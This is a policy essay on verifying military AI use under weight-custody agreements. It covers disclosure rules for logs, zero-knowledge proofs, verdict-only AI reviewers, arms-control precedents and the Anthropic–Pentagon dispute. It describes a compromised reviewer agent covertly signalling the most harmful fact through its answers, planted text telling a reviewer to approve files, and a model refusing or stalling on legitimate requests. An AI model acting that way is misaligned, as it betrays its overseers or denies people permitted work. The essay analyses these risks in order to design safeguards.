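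*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* shows how to do this field by field. The operator first hashes the complete details, then decides how much of each field a given reader may see. The parties can tighten or relax the disclosure rule years later without altering the log. Arms-control researchers have explored similar ideas in works such as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

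Hashes have to arrive on a fixed schedule, or inspectors could infer activity from their timing even without seeing the log entries. An operator can send one every hour and add a blank entry when nothing has happened. Other parts of the custody system may still reveal when activity occurs. If an inspector has to approve every run, that inspector knows when it started. States that hold shares of the decryption key learn something from each request for it, unless the chips send requests at fixed intervals. The on-site inspectors could live at the facility for months at a time and report only breaches, although they would still remember the dates of what they saw.

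Delaying the release of logs works for military secrets that go stale. A submarine's position matters much less after six months, although its patrol patterns may matter for years. But Daley warns that an inspectorate can only report a forbidden run, not warn of it, if it discovers the run after someone has trained and copied the model. If the operator sends hashes of the logs immediately and the contents later, it at least cannot rewrite the record undetected in the meantime.

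AI companies accepted limited versions of such terms in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six METR staff have access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These agreements are useful examples for the wording of a treaty, but they assume that the company wants a credible report. A host state that could redact freely would remove evidence of a violation, so inspectors would need to see how much text was missing, and someone both sides trusted would have to read the missing text.

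Aggregate reports work badly for fine-tuning because the runs are so small. The 104 chips that serve answers at the example facility provide about 75,000 chip-hours a month. Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens takes about 417 chip-hours, which the operator would hide by rounding its report to the nearest thousand. Rounding hides an unlawful run as well as a lawful one, since both use the same amount of computation.

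Totals can also reveal military use, even if they don't identify individual users. If the operator reports 75,000 chip-hours for all users and 71,000 for civilian customers, anyone can work out that the ministry used 4,000. In November 2017, the fitness app Strava published a map that combined its users' exercise routes. Two months later, people used the map to identify military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, where hardly anyone else was using the app.

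### Proofs that keep the data secret

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. The purest example is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a familiar illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. He holds the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them again. She can see the colours, so she can always tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

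With the same kind of mathematics, an operator could in principle prove that a fine-tuning run used an approved program and stayed below a limit, without showing anyone the data. This works only for rules that a computer can test exactly. Some claims depend on something outside the computation, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory measurement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that quick checks of such claims face limits even when nothing has to be kept secret. Deciding whether a collection of sonar reports counts as weapons work also takes judgement.

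A proof, like a replay audit, covers only the computation that the operator chose to show. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography in AI, writes the guarantee of a computing certificate as Output = Program(Input), which does not show what else the same chips ran.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also leave information about a model's use exposed. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial AI services and lists what it still leaks. Users can see the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its answers and any declared outages, most of which such services already reveal. The design deliberately omits a running count of requests, which would have the same weakness as the numbered log entries. The remaining leaks are tolerable for a company, but timing and length may be most of what a rival wants to know about a military headquarters' use of a model.

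### A reviewer that gives only a verdict

An AI model could read the records and judge them where no exact test exists. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliance tests should output no more than yes or no. That limit makes sense for an AI reviewer, because its explanations could leak information it was told to keep secret. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave language models a secret word and had them write stories. When told not to reveal the word "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens above the Atlantic. In a test with two options, the secret word could be identified from the stories 70 to 79 per cent of the time for four models, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

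In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a reviewer of this kind. A program inside a hardware enclave uses a language model to read the private files and answer an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A simple filter blocks any other output. Rowstron tested it on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret, and asked about five properties, such as whether the code implemented the system the paper described. The reviewer could tell the right code from the wrong code. Military records would be a much harder test, since their owner might try to deceive the reviewer.

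Each answer has four possible values and so carries at most two bits. A session of 40 questions can therefore leak no more than:

40 × 2 = 80 bits

Rowstron points out that this is too little to recover a 256-bit key. That is true of one session, but four would carry 320 bits, so an inspectorate would need to cap the total number of bits over the life of the agreement.

Limiting the number of bits that leak does not limit the damage either, because a single bit can answer a question such as "Do the training data cover the northern strait?" *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes this point about AI agents in general. An ordinary faulty program leaks arbitrary scraps of a file, most of them harmless, but a capable agent can pick the most harmful fact and use the whole channel to send it. The agent may not need to agree on a code with the recipient beforehand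 if both can work out which fact matters most.

A custody treaty should therefore fix both the questions and their number. The answers should be reduced to two, "pass" and "investigate", because a compromised reviewer could send a signal by choosing between "false" and "unsure". Each answer should also take the same amount of time. Rowstron gives 20 minutes as an example.

The inspected ministry can cheat as well, by planting text in its files that tells the reviewer to approve them. Rowstron concedes that the reviewer cannot avoid reading such text. His system instead keeps a hash chain of every file read, so the ministry cannot later deny what it showed. But the readable version of that record is encrypted so that only the ministry can open it, so a treaty would have to give inspectors a way to read it in a dispute.

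### Lessons from warhead inspection

Nuclear physicists have worked for decades on the similar problem of confirming that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one. One method compares the object with a "golden copy", such as a warhead from a randomly chosen missile known to be in service. An instrument measures both, and an information barrier hides the measurements and displays only the agreed result.

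Both sides then need to trust the barrier. The host state worries that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to approve a fake. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a digital barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of parts too small for X-ray inspection to resolve.

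They therefore built one with no digital parts. It has about 500 ordinary components, each around a centimetre in size, and only 15 handle the raw signal. The instrument sends neutrons through the object and counts those that arrive within two agreed intervals, which shows whether a particular type of uranium has absorbed some of them. Inspectors see the counts on a row of small lights. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam for both the golden copy and the suspect object, so inspectors can compare the two counts but cannot calculate what is inside either object. In the experiment, repeated measurements of highly enriched uranium agreed with each other, and depleted uranium, used as the fake, gave a different count.

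Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a component before delivery, and they leave the rules for certifying the device to future work. Nobody could build an AI reviewer from 500 parts, but the sealed server that runs it could have a single outward connection, through a circuit simple enough to X-ray, to two lamps marked "pass" and "investigate". Even if the host state did not trust the server, it could rely on the circuit to limit what inspectors learned from it. The inspectors would still need other evidence that the right lamp had come on.

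### Keeping inspectors away from other secrets

Some of the worst leaks come from inspectors' visits rather than from the log. An inspector who enters a naval base to count drives will also see which ships are in port. A ministry can avoid this by using covered models only in a separate building, far from any base, where inspectors can be as thorough as they like. This reduces assurance very little, provided that all the ministry's covered weights are moved there. However, it costs money and gives a rival one obvious target in a war.

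Where the ministry cannot separate the work, it could borrow managed access from the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a challenge inspection, the suspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether certain listed substances are present, or let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which they choose at random. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way.

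These rules would adapt quite well to a building full of servers, where staff can switch off screens and cover equipment. They help less with the log, because the sensitive material in it is what the inspectors have come to check. The convention also allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, far longer than a state needs to move a server.

The most drastic option is to exempt military use altogether, which also has a precedent in nuclear safeguards. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives. Submarine reactors are the main example. The state must declare that it will not use the material for weapons while it is outside safeguards, and that the use does not break any earlier promise. It must also agree with the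 IAEA on the period or circumstances of the withdrawal, and keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The IAEA's consent covers only these arrangements, so the agency does not approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. No state used the clause in the half-century after the agency published the model agreement in 1972.

A similar clause for weights might let a navy take one copy of a named model for two years, on condition that it does not use the copy for certain purposes. The IAEA applies safeguards to uranium again as soon as it returns to peaceful use. But a navy that returns a drive of weights may have kept a copy, so in practice a single withdrawal would end custody of that model. If negotiators need such a clause to win support for an agreement, they should at least limit it to older models, or require the copy to stay in a sealed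 machine whose drives inspectors can count.

### One military run under three rules

Suppose a navy fine-tunes the example model on 200 million tokens of sonar reports, and that the agreement permits this. At six FLOP per weight for each token, the run needs 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which takes 256 H100s about three and a quarter hours. The operator makes one complete entry and hashes it. What inspectors receive depends on the disclosure rule:

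| Field | Full entry | Grouped and delayed | Hash and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 June, 02:10 to 05:25 | April to June | Not shown |
| Site | Naval base, building 6 | Navy | Not shown |
| Data | "Strait sonar reports, January to June" | Surveillance | Not shown |
| Test | "Quiet diesel submarines, shallow water", 61% found | Not shown | Not shown |
| Computation | 256 H100s for 3.3 hours | Under 1,000 chip-hours | Not shown |
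| Inspectors receive | The entry within an hour | The summary on 28 September | Hourly hashes, then "pass" |

A rival that sees the full entry learns that the navy is looking for diesel submarines in a particular strait and misses about four in ten of them. The rival could send more submarines there the same week. If it sees only the grouped version, it learns in late September that the navy did some work on surveillance in the spring. It learns almost nothing from the hash and the verdict, although the new weights need a drive, and inspectors who count the drives may notice an extra one.

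Suppose the agreement forbids training a model to choose targets without human approval, and the navy hid 10 million tokens of such material among the sonar reports. The full entry would not show this, but inspectors could ask to examine the data the next morning. Under the grouped rule, they would wait 109 days for a summary that gave them no reason to examine the data. Under the third rule, an automated reviewer would read the whole dataset. A model with 100 billion weights could do this in about three and a half hours on eight H100s, fast enough to review every run instead of a sample.

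In this example, the rule that reveals least also gives inspectors a better chance than the grouped rule does, as long as the reviewer is competent and both sides trust the machine it runs on. The reviewer's mistakes would reduce the navy's secrecy. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of lawful runs and the facility carried out 400 a year, people would have to investigate about four lawful runs each year, including some military runs that the navy had good reason to hide.

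## Whether defence ministries would accept the terms

A defence ministry would have to agree to these rules before inspectors could apply them, and none has yet had to decide. The nearest evidence is a 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) over two limits on how the armed forces could use Anthropic's models.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

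American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, and asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

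On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or make it supply the models without limits, using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

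Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts disagreed with each other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

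The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court thought one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping judges out of military AI purchases during a war. On 25 September, it upheld the designation two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

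Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit depended largely on whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate and deceptive subversion. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

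After the California ruling, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that about 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September. The replacements include OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and GenAI.mil now offers versions tuned for government use. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

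Other parts of the American government have been more conciliatory towards Anthropic. *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类*, a report in Chinese by 杨, recalls that the commerce secretary had described the company as reconciled with the government. Michael replied that he was glad, but that his department still needed unconstrained use for every lawful purpose. The *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes wording in a defence spending bill in Congress that would stop the Pentagon from designating domestic companies for refusing contract terms. Diplomats negotiating a custody agreement could likewise find that their own defence ministry rejects terms the rest of the government would accept.

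### A commander's case against outside limits

A warship's crew might use a model to sort radar tracks during a missile attack. If the model stalls because the task resembles one its maker has forbidden, the crew has seconds to find another way to sort them. The wording of a limit can also be unclear. An officer who approves forty targets a minute is formally in control, but a supplier might reasonably call that autonomous warfare. The supplier could also change its interpretation after the armed forces have built their plans around the model, and voters can't hold it accountable if the ship sinks.

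Testing may not remove the doubt. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like physical hardware. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

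A small real example of the problem occurred in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no sign of malice or negligence. Such a delay is an annoyance for a health official, but it could kill a ship's crew.

This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic, which had offered to help the Pentagon move to a different model. The Pentagon had also tolerated the limits for some time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

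The objection to outside control would apply more strongly to custody. In a March memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable its model in the middle of a war. The government later conceded that the company had no access to deployed models. Under some custody designs, however, foreign governments could stop a model from running because they would hold parts of its decryption key. An inspector would also have to approve each fine-tuning run, even during a crisis. Michael complained that Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission whenever they needed an exception to its limits, and he would probably object at least as much to asking Beijing.

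Negotiators could meet much of this objection by requiring advance approval only for copying or moving stored weights, most of which a navy can do in peacetime. Inspectors would still receive a record of each fine-tuning run and deployment, but they could not delay either one. Each ministry would also need to be able to restart the models it already had without asking another state for a key.

The dispute is much weaker evidence about whether the Pentagon would accept logging. Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses, whereas a log need not forbid anything. The company also could not offer Chinese concessions in return, while a custody agreement would let American inspectors see Chinese logs. The "any lawful use" wording does not rule out a treaty either, because the United States can change what is lawful by ratifying one and passing any necessary legislation. On the other hand, Anthropic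 is an American company with a security clearance, while some inspectors would come from countries the Pentagon prepares to fight.

Because of the appeals ruling, a developer may need the government's agreement before it places a model for military use in custody. If openly enforcing a contract limit can count as a supply-chain risk, a lock to which inspectors hold a key presumably can too.

### What the armed forces already let others see

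According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot read the questions, change the weights or switch the model off. A deployed model stays the same until a new one replaces it entirely. Before each replacement, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model run their own security tests. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits on use and could not see whether the Pentagon kept to them.

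Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, calculates and records a risk score for each question. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitoring cannot block an answer. So the American armed forces have accepted automatic monitoring of a model they use for secret work, at least when they keep the records themselves and the monitoring cannot interfere with operations. This is encouraging for custody, because an agreement could start from a log kept on the same terms. The difficult step would be persuading the ministry to let international inspectors see part of it.

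The armed forces have also accepted close contact with suppliers' staff. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They concern contracts of July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat. A researcher who spoke to The Intercept described company engineers as working "in lockstep" with the department. But engineers are there to make the models work better for the armed forces, which gives the military a reason to tolerate their presence that it wouldn't have with inspectors.

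Another document in the collection describes a model for the Pentagon with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Whichever account is right, the Pentagon evidently wanted a model that behaved differently from the public one.

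A military version made by further training would need its own entry in a custody ledger. Suppose three suppliers each deliver a new military model every two months, and the ministry keeps four copies of each:

3 × 6 × 4 = 72 copies a year

That is a manageable number for inspectors to record. The security tests before each deployment would be a convenient time, because officials are already handling the files and the new model is not yet in operational use.

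### Other governments

European governments have mostly kept military AI out of their general rules. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely. The Act therefore doesn't require France's armed forces to open their AI systems even to European regulators. Britain is outside the EU, but in 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which also leaves out national defence.

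Britain and France endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls for states to develop military AI with methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. It isn't binding and gives outsiders no right to inspect these systems, but a ministry that follows it should already have many of the records a custody log would need.

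China did not endorse the declaration. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. It has accepted foreign inspections as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it doesn't object to inspectors on principle. But it has refused to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. It could make a similar argument about AI as long as American models are ahead.

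In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to admit inspectors. The two governments now have an AI dialogue, but disputes over other issues can easily disrupt such talks. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

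### When rivals let inspectors in

The most encouraging precedent is the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side could station up to thirty inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. For thirteen years they checked any outgoing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. The inspectors mostly stayed at the gates, so each country could admit its rival's officials without showing them how its plant worked.

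The Chemical Weapons Convention gave inspectors more access. They watched the United States and Russia destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, and they regularly visit civilian chemical plants. But the US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Other members may well think a refusal breaks the convention, but the United States joined on these terms. Defence ministries would probably demand similar exceptions to the custody terms.

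The 1963 test-ban talks failed to produce such a compromise. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspectors needed to visit because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. If one of 70 suspicious tremors in a year were a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random, three visits would have a 4 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. Good seismic data would improve both figures, but neither number of visits could make detection close to certain.

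Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but it required suitable geology, difficult construction and hiding other traces of the test. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents stressed the conditions that made cheating easy while supporters stressed the difficulties. Custody of model weights would invite the same argument, because critics could always object that a state might keep a copy on a hidden drive.

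Talks on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft protocol. Daley lists disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. These disputes were harder to settle because biotechnology firms and weapons programmes use some of the same equipment, so inspectors looking for a weapon could easily learn a company's manufacturing process.

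| Case | Result | Same rights for both sides | Sites separate from other secrets | States could manage without the weapon | Rough equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Accepted | Yes | Mostly, since inspectors stayed at the gate | Yes, they kept other missiles | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Accepted | Yes | Mostly, at stores and destruction plants | Yes | Less important |
| Test ban, 1963 | Refused | Yes | No, a test could be almost anywhere | No, they wanted to test new warheads | No, the US had far more warheads |
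| Bioweapons protocol | Refused | Yes, on paper | No | Yes, but they wanted to keep defensive research | No, the US had more industry to expose |
| Custody of weights | Undecided | Possible | Only in dedicated buildings | One model, yes; AI in general, no | The US leads |

Four cases are too few to prove which conditions matter most. Both successes also concerned weapons that states had agreed to destroy, so inspectors only had to find one to show a breach. Custody would let ministries go on using their models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones.

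Reciprocity is the easiest of these conditions to write into an agreement, but it can still affect the parties unequally. If one navy makes 400 fine-tuning runs a year and its rival makes 20, the same logging rule reveals far more about the first navy's habits.

Housing the models at separate sites would take more work. The Pentagon runs commercial models on several networks, including inside Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system. Inspectors who examined a model there might also see maps, targets and reports from secret sources. Moving every covered model to its own building would reduce that risk, but the models' outputs would still have to reach Maven, and the Pentagon would want assurance that inspectors couldn't follow them into the system.

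Whether AI is replaceable depends on what an agreement covers. The Pentagon moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models in less than seven months, so it could probably accept strict custody of one supplier's model if it had alternatives. No large military is likely to give up AI as a whole the way the superpowers gave up medium-range missiles. Even a single model would be hard to give up if it was clearly the best available.

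Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are equally vulnerable, whereas a lead in AI might become permanent. If American officials expect a permanent lead, they have little reason to let China see how they use their best models, but they have more reason to bargain if they think the lead is temporary.

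Fear of the technology may matter as much as any of these conditions. Finke argues that states accepted unprecedented nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war would be intolerable. The Pentagon's leadership doesn't appear to feel that way about AI. Constantin reports that Michael dismissed a widely read warning about AI from an Anthropic researcher. A serious accident could change such views quickly, which is a reason to have workable terms ready beforehand.

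### Four bargains

Negotiators could treat military use in at least four ways. No ministry has answered such an offer, so the ratings below are judgements based on the Pentagon dispute and the precedents.

| Bargain | Likely acceptance | Assurance about military use |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage: inspectors read every military log | Very low | High at declared sites |
| Sealed logs: the ministry keeps them and opens some on demand | Low to moderate | Moderate, or low if it can refuse |
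| Quota: the ministry may use a fixed number of chips without monitoring | Moderate | Low if covered weights may run on them |
| Exclusion: military use is outside the agreement | High | Almost none |

Full coverage would be the easiest option to check, but defence ministries would be least likely to accept it because the logs would reveal so much about their operations. It may be realistic for a model that both sides consider too dangerous to use at all, since the log should be empty and would therefore reveal little.

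Sealed logs are closer to what the Pentagon has already accepted. The ministry would keep the records on its own premises and give inspectors only hashes, with a reviewer or a limited inspection to settle doubts. Much would depend on how many entries inspectors could open. If they opened three at random from 400 runs a year, they would have less than a 1 per cent chance of catching a single forbidden run, and opening seven would give them less than a 2 per cent chance. Negotiators could spend months raising the number from three to seven and gain little assurance. They would do better to argue for an automated check of every run.

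The ministry would also want the right to refuse inspections in an emergency, as the American president can under the chemical weapons law. An agreement could allow a few refusals a year if the ministry preserved the records and opened them after an agreed delay. Repeated refusals would let the other side suspend inspections of its own enclaves.

A quota of unmonitored chips is attractive to a ministry because it leaves some of its work entirely private. It also gives negotiators a number to bargain over. But a quota that sounds small can allow a great deal. At the speeds used in earlier examples, 1,000 H100s could do any one of the following:

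| Use of 1,000 H100s | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the example model | About 8.6 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day |
| Fine-tune it on a billion tokens | About 4 hours |
| Reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft treaty bans all training | About 29 days |
| Train a similar model from scratch | Nearly 5 years |

The quota would stop a ministry from secretly building a model as large as the example, but would barely restrict its use of one it already had. If covered weights may run on these chips, the ministry can fine-tune them for any purpose overnight. Banning covered weights from the chips would be much better for custody, but ministries would value the quota less because it would protect only work with public or older models. Inspectors would also still have to make sure that nobody carries the weights across the corridor on a drive.

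The European precedents suggest that defence ministries are most likely to accept an agreement that exempts military use. Such an agreement would also leave out the uses that rival governments fear most. A company could give its best model to the ministry, and inspectors could no longer track it. The agreement would still help protect civilian copies from theft, and it could require the company to record each copy it handed over. Inspectors would then know which models the ministry had received, but not how it used them or how many more copies it made.

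A sensible opening offer might combine parts of these bargains. The ministry would report every covered model it received, keep sealed logs of fine-tuning, and run only models outside the agreement on its unmonitored chips. In return, it would get the same information from its rival. This would provide much less assurance than full coverage but more than exclusion, and the ministry wouldn't need an inspector's permission to use a model in battle.

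Any ministry would also want to be able to withdraw. Finke recommends allowing this in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. This reasoning suits a limit on training better than custody, because a withdrawing state could copy its weights in minutes once inspectors left. The notice period would still give other governments four months to negotiate while the seals and cameras stayed in place. A ministry that expected a war within weeks would probably demand a shorter period.

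The two sides could learn a lot from trials before settling the terms. Daley describes an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He wants similar work on AI to proceed in much shorter cycles. In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later both countries ratified an older treaty limiting the size of such explosions. For custody, each defence ministry could set up a small enclave with a harmless model and invented military records, then let the other side's experts try to extract secrets from its log. If a ministry could see exactly what its rivals learned, it could better judge how much of a real log to share.
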